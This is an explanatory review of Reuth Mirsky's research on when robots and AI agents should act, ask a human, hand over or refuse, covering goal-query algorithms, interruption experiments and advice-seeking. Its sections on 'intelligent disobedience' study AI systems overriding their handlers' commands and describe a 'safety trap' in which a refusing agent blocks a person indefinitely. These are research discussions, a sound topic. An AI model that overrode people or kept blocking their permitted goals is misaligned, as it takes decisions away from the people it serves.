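# Reuth Mirsky's work on when AI agents should ask humans for help

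## When an agent should act, ask, hand over or refuse

Reuth Mirsky is a computer scientist at Tufts University who studies how robots and software agents can work with people, especially when they should ask a person for help. *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical case. A hospital robot fetches medicine for a physician, and the right medicine depends on which patient's room the physician is walking to. The physician sets off north and could be heading to either of two rooms. The robot can go to the medicine cabinet in either case, but there it has to choose a medicine. If the physician's destination is still unclear, the robot must guess, wait or find out.

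An agent in this position can act on its best guess, ask a human, hand control of the task over to a human, or refuse because the instruction looks like a mistake. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) gives an example of a handover, in which a surgical robot that stitches a wound by itself calls the surgeon back when unexpected bleeding starts. Mirsky also mentions software that alerts a physician who has prescribed what seems to be the wrong dose; a robot that refused to deliver the dose would go one step further. Each response has a drawback. A wrong guess means a second trip, a question takes some of the physician's attention, a handover leaves the human with work the robot was meant to do, and a refusal may block someone who was right.

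Mirsky has studied when an agent should act, ask, hand over or refuse, mostly in separate papers with different co-authors and aims. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Texas at Austin from 2019 to 2022 and a senior lecturer at Bar-Ilan University until 2024, when she moved to Tufts. Her doctorate was on plan recognition, working out from someone's actions what they are trying to do and how, and her laboratory now develops algorithms that infer teammates' goals and negotiate courses of action with them, according to Tufts University.

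### Two kinds of question

"Asking for help" covers two different things in these papers. One is a goal question, which an agent asks to learn what a person is trying to do. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Mirsky, Macke and colleagues, 2020) studies a simulated version of the hospital errand in which one agent heads for a workstation and the other fetches the tool for it. The fetcher may ask "What is your goal workstation?" or whether the goal is in some smaller set of stations. It then works out its own next move. The fetcher cannot rely on an agreed routine because this is ad hoc teamwork, meaning cooperation with teammates the agent has not met or trained with before.

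An advice request is an agent's question about which action it should take itself. In Avraham and Mirsky (2024), *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries*, a learning agent shares control of a system with a partner whose decision rule it cannot see. The learning agent can ask for an action from an oracle, the paper's term for a source of answers such as a human operator. One type of oracle, the "teacher", knows the whole system and names the action with the best eventual result, even if that action looks wrong in the short run.

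A physician can say which room they are going to without knowing anything about the robot, but to tell it what to do next, they would need to know where it is and what it can carry. A stated goal also stays useful for the rest of the errand, while advice about what to do next covers one action in one situation.

Most of Mirsky's work on asking concerns questions about goals. "The queries are about the goals of the other agents," she told Schiff (2020) in the university news article *Investigating How to Make Robots Better Team Members*. She also described when such questions are worth asking. A robot that checks the inventory at the same hour every day has no reason to ask about it. Asking is useful in the window when the goal is unclear and the robot might take a wrong action without asking. Her papers from 2020 and 2021 calculate when that window opens and closes.

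### Refusing in order to help

Mirsky models refusal on the guide dog. Trainers use the term "intelligent disobedience" for a dog's ability to ignore a command that would endanger its handler. Mirsky applies the term to robots and software that decline or override an instruction in order to protect the person or the instruction's purpose.

A guide dog and its handler divide the work at a street crossing, as the Seeing Eye, an American guide-dog school, describes in *Seeing Eye Dogs*. The handler listens to the traffic and gives the "forward" command when cars are moving parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for cars the handler may miss, such as one turning right on red or running the light, and stays put until the way is clear. The handler still decides where the pair is going, but the dog has a narrow veto because it can see the cars.

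According to the Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience?* (2025), trainers wait until a guide dog has mastered the ordinary commands, then stage hazards such as a car reversing unexpectedly, give the command anyway, and reward the dog for holding back. Handlers also have to learn not to insist. One of the center's graduates, Eitan, heard the pedestrian signal at a crossing in Tel Aviv and told his dog Luna to go forward, but she did not move. When he tried again, she backed up, and a motorcycle then ran the red light. The center tells the story partly to raise money, and it gives no figures on how often its dogs refuse without cause.

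Some automatic safety stops do not count as intelligent disobedience. *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) excludes a smart wheelchair that will not let its user hit a wall, because the chair follows a fixed constraint and does not reason about where its user wants to go. Intelligent disobedience also does not require danger. *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) gives the example of an intelligent cane that directs a person to another route because the chosen one is blocked. The blocked route would not have harmed the person, but it would have kept them from arriving. In that paper, an intelligently disobedient robot disobeys by design and on its handler's behalf. The broader notion of "AI rebel agents", from the researchers Alexandra Coman and David Aha, also includes machines that disobey by accident or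 for their own ends.

### One street crossing in five steps

*The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, which Mirsky wrote with the roboticist Peter Stone, asks whether anyone can build a robot that replaces or surpasses a guide dog. Part of the motivation is the limited supply of guide dogs. Only about 2% of blind people work with one, and Mirsky and Stone put the cost of breeding, raising, training and placing each dog at over $50,000. The paper, which appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas, sets out in five steps what such a robot would have to be able to decide. It doesn't present a working robot or any experiments.

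The running example is a handler at the curb who wants to cross and does not know that a vehicle is coming. The robot has stopped, and the handler says "hop up", the usual command for getting a stalled guide dog to move.

The robot starts from its global objectives, which apply whatever the handler asks for. The relevant one here is keeping the handler safe, though Mirsky and Stone also include social norms and practical limits such as battery time.

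The handler also has local objectives, meaning what they want now, such as reaching a pharmacy across the road. A dog cannot ask what these are. Mirsky and Stone see the ability to speak to and question the handler as one way a robot might surpass a dog. They add that the robot's designers would need to work out when communication is valuable and when it is just an interruption.

A handler may be able to reach the same destination by either of two nearby crossings. The third step, plan recognition, means working out which one they intend to use. This is the same problem as in the example of the physician walking north, and Mirsky and Stone cite the 2020 paper on goal questions here. An observer that can talk to the person can ask which plan they are following instead of waiting for their next few steps to reveal it.

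The robot then checks whether the plan is consistent with the objectives. Stepping forward would put the handler in front of the vehicle, so the plan conflicts with safety. A plan that conflicts with a strict global objective, as this one does, cannot go ahead. If a plan conflicts only with a local objective, the robot may ask for clarification or explain the inconsistency, which may resolve the conflict.

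If no vehicle were coming and the handler turned toward a crossing that leads away from the pharmacy, the robot could ask about the change instead of refusing to follow. Refusing might overrule someone who has simply decided to buy bread first, while asking would settle the matter in a few seconds. Mirsky and Stone propose scoring a robot partly by the percentage of conflicts it resolves without disobeying.

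In the case with the vehicle, the robot's last step is mediation, in which it decides how to handle the conflict. It may stand and wait for the road to clear, or lead the handler to the other crossing. It may also need to hold back a walking person by force without hurting them. A slow drift toward the edge of the sidewalk calls for a different response than a passing car does.

### Choosing between a question and an override

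In the 2021 version, questions come before mediation. When Mirsky restated the model in 2025, she listed "seeking clarification" as part of mediation, along with proposing another plan and, "if necessary", overriding the command. An agent that has already found a conflict, possibly a dangerous one, may now ask about it. "If necessary" suggests that overriding comes last, but neither version has a rule for choosing between asking and overriding.

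In the "hop up" case, asking the handler a question fails for two reasons. The vehicle is seconds away and may arrive before the handler answers. Even with more time, the answer to "Do you want to cross?" would not change what the robot should do, because the robot already knows that the handler wants to cross and the handler does not know about the vehicle. A question is useful when the person knows something that the robot does not and that would change what the robot does.

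Mirsky also describes a case where the hazard is further off. A guide robot's handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself, but the route later leads to a crossing the handler cannot safely navigate. The robot has time to propose a different route and discuss it with the handler, who may well have something to add. For example, a friend could be waiting at the crossing to help. Overriding the turn without discussion would therefore seem hard to justify.

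The two responses can also be combined. At the curb, standing still is safe, so the robot can refuse first and then ask whether the handler would rather wait or use the other crossing. Halfway across the road, standing still is dangerous, so that order no longer works. A usable rule would have to account for at least the time left before harm, the time an answer takes, and what happens to the person during the pause. It would also have to cover what happens after a refusal, which the five steps barely do. Mirsky and Stone acknowledge in their second paper that Coman and Aha's account covers how a rebellion is carried out and what follows it, while their own has little on either. They accept that a robot that changes the route should do so in a way the handler can understand and accept.

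Mirsky's formal models don't provide the missing rule, because each leaves out one of the options. In Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2021), *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, the robot can act or ask, and an algorithm decides whether a question is worth asking. But the teammate in this model always plans optimally, so the robot never encounters a plan it should resist.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models an agent that can refuse but cannot ask questions. A leader (the handler) proposes an action, and a follower (the guide) obeys or disobeys. If the follower obeys, the action goes ahead; if it disobeys, nothing changes. The leader can recognize an action that reaches the goal but cannot tell which of the other actions are harmful. The follower can tell which actions reach the goal, which are harmful and which are harmless. The leader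 scores +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm, while the follower scores +1 for blocking a harmful action and −1 for blocking a harmless one. Under optimal play, the follower blocks harmful actions and obeys otherwise. The leader then reaches the goal whenever a safe path exists, even though the follower gets no reward for this. The follower has nothing to ask because it already knows which actions lead to the goal.

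The game does show how a good refuser can fail. Hornig and Mirsky define a "safety trap" as a set of states in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads only to another state in the set. If the handler keeps proposing harmful actions there, the follower can keep earning a point for blocking each one, and the handler stays safe but never reaches the goal. Asking a question could not help the follower find a path to the goal, because by definition there is none. A guide that could speak might still tell the handler this and ask whether another destination would do.

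The street crossing does not quite fit the game because Hornig and Mirsky assume an environment that does not change, a limitation they acknowledge. The vehicle never drives past, so the obvious remedy of waiting a moment and then crossing is not available. They present the game as covering two of the five steps, the global objective and the consistency check, which leaves mediation for later work.

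### Where asking fits in the wider program

Mirsky described how these strands connect in a 2025 talk at the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conference. In the abstract, *Bad AI, Good AI*, she treats the guide robot as the overall challenge and draws three research problems from it: reasoning about other agents' goals, "choosing when to interrupt", and interacting in a tightly coupled physical environment.

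Mirsky cites a method that learns in advance how an agent would pursue each possible goal, then uses this to infer the goal of an agent it observes. She also cites measurements of how people's movements change as they learn to work with an exoskeleton, because a robot that may have to resist its handler needs some idea of the handler's physical abilities. On interruption, she cites an experiment by Mannem and colleagues in which people rated a robot that asked questions as less helpful.

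The first two problems are linked because the more a robot can infer from watching, the fewer questions it has to ask. It still has to ask in cases like the medicine cabinet, where it cannot infer enough in time. Together, recognition and interruption address whether the robot should speak. Whether it should ask or override is a separate decision, which the abstract does not list as its own problem.

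## Asking people about their goals, 2018–2021

Mirsky's work on questions began with software that monitors students. VirtualLabs is a teaching program in which students mix simulated chemicals. In one exercise, a student gets four substances, A to D, and has to find out which react. Most students mix them two at a time, while others pour all four into one flask. A student who has just mixed A with B could be doing either. A program that recognized each student's strategy would help teachers whose classes are too large for them to watch everyone, and it could ask the student when the strategy was unclear.

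*Sequential plan recognition* (2018), a journal article by Mirsky, Roni Stern, Ya'akov Gal and Meir Kalech, presents a method for choosing which question such a program should ask. The four had already presented the method and its first test results in a 2017 conference paper with the same title.

### Picking the question that separates the hypotheses

The program starts with a library of plans that breaks each goal down into smaller actions. A hypothesis is a set of plans that together account for everything the student has done so far. It can contain several plans, because students pursue more than one goal at a time and make mistakes. In the chemistry exercises, the number of hypotheses grew from an average of 19 after three actions to 11,759 after seven.

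Mirsky and colleagues ask the student about a single plan within a hypothesis, for example whether the student is testing the substances in pairs. Many hypotheses may share that plan, so one answer can remove a large number of them. If they asked whether a complete hypothesis was correct, a "no" would remove only one candidate out of thousands. Asking the student to spell out the whole plan would take a long time and could lead to errors.

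After a "no", the program drops every hypothesis that contains the plan or a more detailed version of it. After a "yes", it keeps any hypothesis with a plan that could still develop into one the "yes" allows. The student is only partway through, so two plans that look different now can still become the same finished plan. Mirsky and colleagues prove that these rules never discard the correct hypothesis. The program keeps asking until one hypothesis remains or it has no plans left to ask about.

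They compared four ways of choosing the next plan to ask about:

- Random choice, as a baseline.
- A plan from the single most probable hypothesis.
- The plan with the highest total probability, adding up all the hypotheses that contain it.
- The plan that leaves the least expected entropy, a measure of how uncertain the program still is. For each possible question, the program works out the uncertainty left after a "yes" and after a "no", and weights each by how likely that answer is.

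When nearly every hypothesis contains the same plan, that plan has the highest total probability, but the program will learn very little by asking about it because the student will almost certainly say "yes." The entropy rule avoids questions with such predictable answers.

The tests used 100 simulated problems and 35 logs of real students working in VirtualLabs. Experts had marked the correct hypothesis in each log, so the researchers could work out the answers without interrupting students. The table gives the average number of questions each rule needed, after six observed actions, to narrow the hypotheses as far as it could.

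| Rule | VirtualLabs logs | Simulated problems |
|---|---|---|
| Least expected entropy | 17.2 | 23.5 |
| Highest total probability | 17.7 | 25.2 |
| Most probable hypothesis | 19.8 | 25.4 |
| Random choice | 36.3 | 29.0 |

In the chemistry logs, the entropy rule needed about 19 fewer questions than random choice, the largest gap in the results. After three actions the difference was only two questions. Most of the reduction came from using any sensible rule, and the total-probability rule stayed within about one question of the entropy rule throughout these logs. The entropy rule's lead was more reliable over the first five questions, which matter most in practice because few students would put up with 17 questions about six actions. In the simulated problems, no rule could narrow the hypotheses below about 30% of the original set, which Mirsky and colleagues attribute to ambiguity that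 no further question could resolve.

All four rules are meant to keep the number of questions down, but none gives the program a way to decide that a question isn't worth asking. The program has no task of its own, so it can't judge whether an answer would change what it does.

### The tool-fetching task

In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, Mirsky and colleagues gave the observer the job of a fetcher, which brings a tool to a teammate's workstation. The simulated task takes place on a grid with a toolbox and several workstations, each of which needs a different tool. The teammate, called the worker, walks to its station by a shortest route. In each time step, an agent can move one square or stay put. The fetcher can also pick up a tool, but it can carry only one at a time.

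If the fetcher asks a question, it uses up a time step, and the worker has to spend that step answering instead of walking. The task ends when both agents are at the station with the right tool, and the score is the number of steps the fetcher took. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022), which Mirsky co-wrote, describes the task as designed specifically to test how well an agent communicates.

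Whether a question can help depends on two periods:

- The zone of information lasts from the start until the last step at which the worker's route could still fit either of two goals. After that, the fetcher can tell the goals apart by watching.
- The zone of branching starts when the fetcher's best action depends on the goal and lasts until the end. Before it starts, the fetcher would do the same thing whatever the answer.

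The two periods overlap in the zone of querying, when the fetcher needs the answer and may not be able to get it by watching. Both periods are measured using worst-case distinctiveness, the longest stretch that the best routes to two goals can share. Sarah Keren, Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas introduced this measure in 2014. The zone of querying runs from the end of the fetcher's shared stretch to the end of the worker's, and is empty if the worker's ends first.

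The paper's example has three stations. The worker's routes to stations 1 and 2 can coincide for nine steps, and the fetcher has to choose a tool at step 6. Mirsky and colleagues show in their slides that the zone of querying for these two stations is steps 6 to 9. The best time to ask is step 6, when the fetcher first needs to know. It is never worth asking about station 3, because the worker's route there separates from the others by step 5 at the latest.

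### What a question is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how to value a question. A person is heading for one of two equally likely goals, and the routes to them split at step 6. The robot's own routes split at step 4, so it has to choose two steps before it can see which way the person is going. A wrong guess adds 8 steps.

- Guessing at step 4 costs 4 steps on average, because the robot is wrong half the time.
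- Waiting until step 6 costs 2 steps.
- Asking costs whatever the price of the question is.

Without a question, the robot's best option is to wait, so asking at step 4 is worthwhile only if the penalty for asking is less than 2 steps. By step 5, the robot has already waited one step, so an answer can save only one more. If the person were 90% likely to be heading for one of the goals, guessing at step 4 would waste only 0.8 steps on average, so an answer could save no more than that on average, even if the person's route stayed ambiguous for much longer.

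When the fetcher in the 2020 paper is unsure of the worker's goal and doesn't ask, it waits at the toolbox rather than guessing, so asking is worthwhile whenever waiting would be worse. Mirsky and colleagues tested the timing by going through every optimal route in the three-station example and letting the fetcher ask once, at different steps. Asking at step 6 gave the lowest average time. Some earlier questions were unnecessary because the worker would have revealed the goal anyway, and later ones left the fetcher waiting at the toolbox. Never asking sometimes worked better, when the worker happened to reveal the goal early, but it could also lead to long waits.

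The next test used 100 random 50-by-50 grids with 400 stations each. The fetcher asked yes-or-no questions about half of the stations still possible. The best strategy was to start asking when the zone of querying began and continue until the goal was clear. It took 3.65 more steps than a fetcher that knew the goal from the start, while the best strategy that ignored the zones took 7.25 more. A perfect run averaged 65 steps, so the difference between the two strategies was about 5% of a perfect run. Waiting until the toolbox to ask helped because the fetcher had already ruled out many stations just by watching.

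This comparison depends on which questions the fetcher may ask. Every question took one step, so a fetcher that could ask "What is your goal?" would have learned the worker's goal in one step. Mirsky and colleagues left that question out because it would always take the same number of steps. Choosing among narrower questions matters only if the worker cannot answer the open question or if some questions take more steps than others.

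### Choosing what to ask about

In *Query Content in Sequential One-shot Multi-Agent Limited Inquiries*, Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2020) gave each question a base penalty plus an extra penalty for every station it named. They also placed tools in several toolboxes and made some goals more likely than others.

Asking about a random half of the stations works less well under these conditions. Suppose one toolbox holds the tool for station 1 and another holds the tools for stations 2 and 3. The fetcher first needs to know which toolbox to use. If it asks whether the goal is station 1, either answer identifies the right toolbox, but if it asks about station 2, a "no" leaves both toolboxes possible.

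If station 1 has a 98% chance of being the goal and the other two have 1% each, asking about station 1 will usually identify the goal at once. Macke and colleagues therefore give more weight to likely goals when choosing questions. They also look for questions that separate goals requiring different next moves, and they subtract a penalty for naming stations.

These rules still used the worst case to decide when to start asking. In theory, a worker could take a route that hides its goal for a long time, but hardly any of the routes it might take do so. The fetcher would then ask for information it was probably about to get without asking.

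### The expected divergence point

Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2021) replaced the worst-case number of steps a worker takes to reveal its goal with the average number. In their example grid, two goals lie four columns east of the worker, one of them a row to the north and the other three rows to the south. A worker heading for the northern goal could walk east four times and reveal the goal only on the fifth step. But if the worker picks at random among the shortest routes, the revealing step north is equally likely to be any of the five steps, so on average it is the third. A worker heading for the southern goal takes three steps south, and the first of them comes on average at step 2.

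These averages are expected divergence points. The definition compares two policies, where a policy is a rule that says which action an agent takes in each situation. The divergence point is the first step at which an agent following policy π₂ does something that π₁ would never do. The expected divergence point (EDP) is its average over all the paths that π₂ could produce from the current state s:

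EDP(s, π₁ | π₂) = E[ min { t : π₁(sₜ₋₁, aₜ) = 0 } ]

Here sₜ₋₁ is the state just before step t, and aₜ is the action the agent takes at that step. The order of the policies matters, so the two goals in the example have different values, 3 and 2.

Macke and colleagues calculate the EDP by looking one step ahead. The count is 1 if the next action rules out π₁, and otherwise 1 plus the EDP of the state that follows. Each state's EDP is the average of these counts, weighted by their probabilities. A program repeats the calculation over the whole grid until the values converge. It can do this before the task begins because the values don't depend on what the worker actually does.

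The planning algorithm uses the EDP to estimate how many steps a question would save. It takes the extra steps the fetcher can expect without asking and subtracts the extra steps it can expect after hearing an answer, averaged over the possible answers:

V(q) = E[MC] − Σᵣ P(r) · E[MC | r]

MC is the marginal cost, meaning the cost above that of the lowest-cost plan, and r is an answer to question q. The algorithm estimates MC from the number of steps in which it predicts that the fetcher will not know its best move.

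At every time step, the fetcher checks whether it is in the worst-case zone of querying for any two goals that are still possible. If it isn't, it can already identify a best move and makes it. If it is, it looks for the set of stations whose question has the highest value after subtracting the penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is positive. With 50 stations, there are too many sets to check one by one, so the fetcher uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with 50 candidate questions and combines and slightly alters the better ones over 100 rounds.

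This lets the fetcher stay quiet in cases where it would have asked if it considered only the worst case. If the worker could keep both goals open for several more steps but very probably won't, the expected saving is small and the question may not be worth asking.

### Results on 100 random grids

The main experiment used 100 random instances of a 20-by-20 grid, each with 50 workstations and 5 toolboxes. Starting a question cost 0.5 steps, and the charge for each station named ranged from 0 to 0.5. At a charge of 0.1, for example, a question naming three stations cost 0.8 steps. The new method competed with four others:

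- never asking, and waiting whenever the best move was unclear
- the 2020 method, with a random question once the fetcher was in the zone of querying
- the same method, with questions chosen by probability and price
- the same method, with questions that first settle which toolbox to visit

When the worker tended to choose distant stations, the new method did about as well as the improved versions of the 2020 method if naming stations was free, and far better as the charge rose. The results were closer in the other two settings, reported in the paper's appendix. When all stations were equally likely, the new method was not significantly better than the probability-and-price method at charges up to 0.4 per station. When nearby stations were more likely, the same was true up to 0.2, and two of the older methods did slightly better when naming stations was free. Never asking also did very well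 in that setting, because a worker with a short walk soon reveals the goal.

Macke and colleagues state in their poster that the method outperforms all other strategies, which is too strong given these exceptions. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the method adapts to the penalty for asking. It asked 23% fewer questions as the penalty per station rose from 0 to 0.5. When nearby stations were more likely and the penalty rose, only this method still consistently did better than never asking.

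The method needs more computing time than the alternatives. Calculating the EDP took several hours per grid on average, and each run then took about 9 seconds, compared with less than a quarter of a second for the other methods. Macke and colleagues expect the wait for a person's reply to matter more in practice than the seconds spent choosing a question.

### What the agent has to know in advance

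All of these methods need a list of possible goals, and sequential plan recognition also needs a library of the plans that lead to them. An incomplete list can mislead the agent because the agent works by elimination. If a physician is heading for a room that isn't on the robot's list, each truthful "no" rules out one room and makes the remaining rooms, which are also wrong, look more likely.

The tool-fetching papers also assume that the worker always takes a shortest route. In the 2021 experiments, the fetcher sets a goal's probability to zero as soon as the worker makes a move that doesn't fit a shortest route to it. If a physician stepped aside to let a stretcher pass, the fetcher could rule out their real destination. The EDP allows for uncertainty about which shortest route someone will take. Its definition also covers other policies, so a designer could use it with a more realistic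 model of how people walk, but these experiments did not test one.

The worker also answers every question immediately and truthfully. A single false "no" would permanently remove the correct goal. Mirsky dealt with misleading answers only in later work on advice.

The form of the questions is also fixed in advance. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) notes that earlier research on ad hoc teamwork often allowed no direct communication or only a very restricted protocol, partly because capable language models did not yet exist. It tests agents that talk to each other freely in ordinary language. Such an agent could ask the open question about a person's goal, but it would still have to decide whether to interrupt. *Ask on Demand* (2026) studies teams of software agents that ask each other for help, and it separates the decision to interrupt from the wording of the request. An agent proposes a request,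 and a gate shared by the team approves or denies it. After a denial, the agent carries on alone and may propose another request later.

Finally, the designer has to set the penalty for asking a question. The tool-fetching papers justify this penalty by the demand a question makes on a physician's attention, but they measure it in robot steps, using values the researchers chose. In the illustration with the two routes, the robot should ask if the penalty is 1 step and wait if it is 3. The designer cannot use the model to determine the right penalty for a real physician, and Mannem and colleagues did not measure how people respond to a robot's interruptions until 2023.

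## What questions cost people and when advice helps, 2021–2025

A robot would have less to ask if people walked in ways that revealed their destination early. To test whether people do this, Suriadinata, Macke and colleagues (2021), in *Reasoning about Human Behavior in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, had 45 online players take the worker's role in the tool-fetching task. The fetcher was a program that never asked questions.

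Each player walked to a marked station in 16 layouts. In 14 of them, at least one shortest route was also "legible", meaning it revealed the goal as early as possible, so a player could make the goal clear without walking further. One group of 15 read only a description of their own task. A second group also read that the fetcher had to infer their goal, and the players who used the fewest steps earned a bonus. The third group got the same information and bonus, and were also told to let the fetcher work out the goal in as few moves as possible.

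In those 14 layouts, players took a shortest route in 540 of 630 runs, but 389 of those 540 routes were not legible. The extra information and the bonus made no measurable difference to legibility (p = 0.92), while the explicit instruction did (p = 0.01). Suriadinata and colleagues contradict themselves on how people behave without the instruction. They write in their analysis that most players acted legibly in every group, but they conclude that players need to be told to. The counts fit the conclusion better, since players acted legibly in only 162 of the 630 runs.

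Players who were told to walk in a way that made their goals clear tended to take less direct routes. A hospital could give its physicians the same instruction, but having the agent ask questions may be easier for everyone.

The detours also conflict with the tool-fetching algorithms' assumption of shortest routes. Hanina, Mirsky and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Human Rationality in Ad-hoc Teamwork*, went back to the same players' 720 runs and calculated how often people made a best move from each position they visited. In about 60% of the 399 visited positions they nearly always did, and in another 30% they did so between half and 90% of the time. Hanina and colleagues use these rates to fit a standard model of imperfect choice:

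P(a | s) = exp[λₛ · u(s, a)] / Σ_b exp[λₛ · u(s, b)]

Here u(s, a) is the value of action a in position s, the sum runs over all actions b available in s, and λₛ measures how reliably people choose well. If λₛ is 0, they choose at random, and as it grows, they choose the best action more consistently. A robot with this model could treat a physician's sidestep as weak evidence about the destination instead of ruling a room out. Hanina and colleagues had not yet built a robot that used it.

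### An experiment on interruptions

Mannem and colleagues moved the tool-fetching task into an 8-by-8-meter room to measure how much a goal question burdens the person who answers it. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 30 participants. Each participant had to walk to one of four stations while remembering ten words from a category such as fruits or cities, then write them down there. Each station needed a different pen, which the robot brought.

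A hidden operator drove the robot by remote control, though participants believed it was reacting to them. Everyone began with a control trial without a question. They then did 15 trials in random order with one question each, for a total of 450. The researchers varied three things:

- Wording: the robot asked about one particular station, asked whether the station's sign included a certain shape, or asked the open question "What station are you going to?"
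- Distance: the robot was 1.2, 3, 4.2 or 5 meters away.
- Timing: the question came at the start of the walk or partway through.

The questions hardly affected memory. Participants recalled an average of 7.5 words in the control trial and between 7.5 and 7.6 in every question condition. Only one of 27 comparisons with the control trial was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one at a 5% threshold. In that comparison, 95.7% of the words participants wrote down were on the list when the robot asked from 5 meters away, compared with 97.9% in the control trial. The paper's "accuracy" scores are hard to use because they don't match its own formula. The formula gives about 0.74 for the control trial, but the table of results has 0.52.

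Participants rated the robot less helpful than in the control trial at every distance, with every wording and at both times (p < 0.01 in every case). They found it more distracting only when it asked from 5 meters away or used the open question, and their comfort did not change significantly. The differences were often less than one point on a five-point scale, and participants still rated the robot's helpfulness 3.89 out of 5 overall.

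The earlier planning papers based the penalty for asking a question on time steps or on the number of stations named. In the experiment, participants had to recite three shapes to answer the open question while remembering ten words. Answering yes or no was apparently easier, even when they had to listen to all three shapes first. A realistic penalty would therefore also need to include the effort of answering.

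### Why the ratings are hard to interpret

The robot always brought the right pen, whatever the participant answered, so participants never saw a question prevent a mistake or a robot make one because it had not asked. A physician who had once received the wrong medicine from a robot that did not ask might rate the questions differently.

The comparison also depends on a single control trial, which always came first. Mannem and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been more alert during that trial, but reply that participants rested between trials and that their memory did not decline. Practice could have hidden a decline, however, and neither point explains why opinions of the robot changed. The helpfulness scores are also hard to compare, because half of the score came from a statement that the information the participant gave their teammate was effective, and in the control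 trial the robot had not asked for any.

The findings on distance and timing are weaker still. All the questions at the start of the walk came from 1.2 meters away, while the later ones came from all four distances. At 4.2 and 5 meters, the correct answer to both yes-or-no questions was always "no", while at shorter distances it was more often "yes". Mannem and colleagues suggest that a robot should ask while it is close, even if the question may turn out to be unnecessary, to avoid asking from further away later. The evidence for this is thin, because people felt more distracted at only one of the distances.

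The participants were university students aged 18 to 22, mostly in science and engineering, and were not caring for patients. They also walked to a metronome, one square every five seconds, which left time to stop and answer. Because a question could not slow them down, the experiment does not measure how many steps of delay a question causes, which the planning algorithms need to know. Mannem and colleagues propose combining their findings with estimates of a question's benefit, but there is no obvious way to convert a lower helpfulness rating into steps.

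The best-supported finding is that a brief question can make people think less of a robot without measurably harming their memory. In her 2025 talk abstract, Mirsky reports no objective decline in "team performance", but this overstates the result because the robot's performance was scripted and the researchers measured only the human's memory. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) makes the opposite error, citing the experiment as evidence that timing, content and distance all affect task performance. It also describes an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which interruptions in the middle of a task caused more errors, delay and anxiety than interruptions at natural breaks. A walk across a room may have no such breaks, so the lack of a timing effect there is weak evidence about interrupting a physician in the middle of an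 examination.

People sometimes prefer a robot that asks questions. In *EgoAsk* (2026), participants taught a household robot about personal belongings. They felt less need to keep track of what the robot still had to learn when it asked questions than when they led the teaching. Eleven of the 18 ranked the EgoAsk method first, five preferred a robot that asked after the task, and two preferred to lead. By asking, the robot did a job that participants would otherwise have had to do, whereas participants in the pen experiment had no such job.

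### Asking for advice

An agent that asks for advice lets whoever answers choose its next move, so a bad answer can do direct harm. Avraham and Mirsky studied this problem in a 2024 preprint, which they published at a conference in June 2025.

In their shared-control setup, the agent might be a car and its partner the driver, whose lane changes the car can allow or block without knowing how the driver decides. The agent trains a neural network that gives each of its possible actions a probability. At each step, it can take the network's suggestion or ask an oracle. The paper defines two kinds:

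- The teacher knows the whole system and names the agent's action with the best eventual return: O(s_C, s_E) = arg max G(s_C, a), over the agent's actions.
- The expert knows only the partner's side and names the partner's action with the best immediate reward: O(s_C, s_E) = arg max R(s_E, a), over the partner's actions.

Here s_C is the agent's state, s_E is the partner's state, G is the best return still possible after an action, and R is the reward for the next step. An expert who is right about the partner's next move can still give the agent bad advice about the overall task.

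### Three rules for requesting advice

Avraham and Mirsky compare three rules for deciding when to ask.

**Entropy.** The agent asks if it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty by more than a threshold:

H(s) − H(s | query) > 0.25, where H(s) = −Σₐ p(s, a) log p(s, a)

H(s) is the entropy of the network's action probabilities, which is low when one action is much more likely than the others. To estimate the uncertainty that would remain after an answer, the agent considers each answer it might get and takes that answer's probability from the same network.

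**Utility.** The agent follows the network if its preferred action a* has a high enough probability, p(s, a*) > 0.95, and asks otherwise.

With reinforcement learning, the agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the future reward from asking and from acting without asking in each state s. It updates Q from experience and asks if Q(s, ask) > Q(s, act). It gets 50 points for a successful step, loses 0.3 for a failed one, and gets another 50 whenever its last five steps have all succeeded.

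The first tests used pairs of small abstract machines, one for the agent and one for the partner. If the partner's machine can carry out the action the agent chooses, both move forward. If not, the step counts as a failure and only the partner moves. In "Strategy", the agent has to accept one failure to succeed afterwards. In "Combination lock", it has to find a particular sequence, and a wrong second step leads to a dead end. Advice made little difference in a third test, "Cases", where the partner makes a hidden random choice.

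Avraham and Mirsky also used a lunar-lander simulation in which the partner fires the engines and the agent decides whether to supply fuel. The teacher and the expert always agree in this simulation, so the researchers tested only the teacher. The table gives the average percentage of failed steps when the agent could ask during training and afterwards.

| Rule | Strategy, teacher | Strategy, expert | Lock, teacher | Lock, expert | Lunar lander |
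|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 47.1 | 48.8 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 34.3 |
| Always ask | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 86.5 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 51.8 | 51.4 | 39.6 | 86.3 | 27.5 |
| Utility | 52.6 | 49.1 | 1.0 | 86.5 | 23.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.3 | 56.0 | 3.0 | 87.0 | 28.6 |

### When advice hurt

An agent that always asked the teacher almost never failed. In Strategy, an agent that always asked the expert failed 99% of the time, about twice as often as one that never asked. The expert looks only one step ahead, so it would not recommend the failure that makes later success possible. In Combination lock, every rule failed about as often with the expert's advice as random choice did, 87% of the time.

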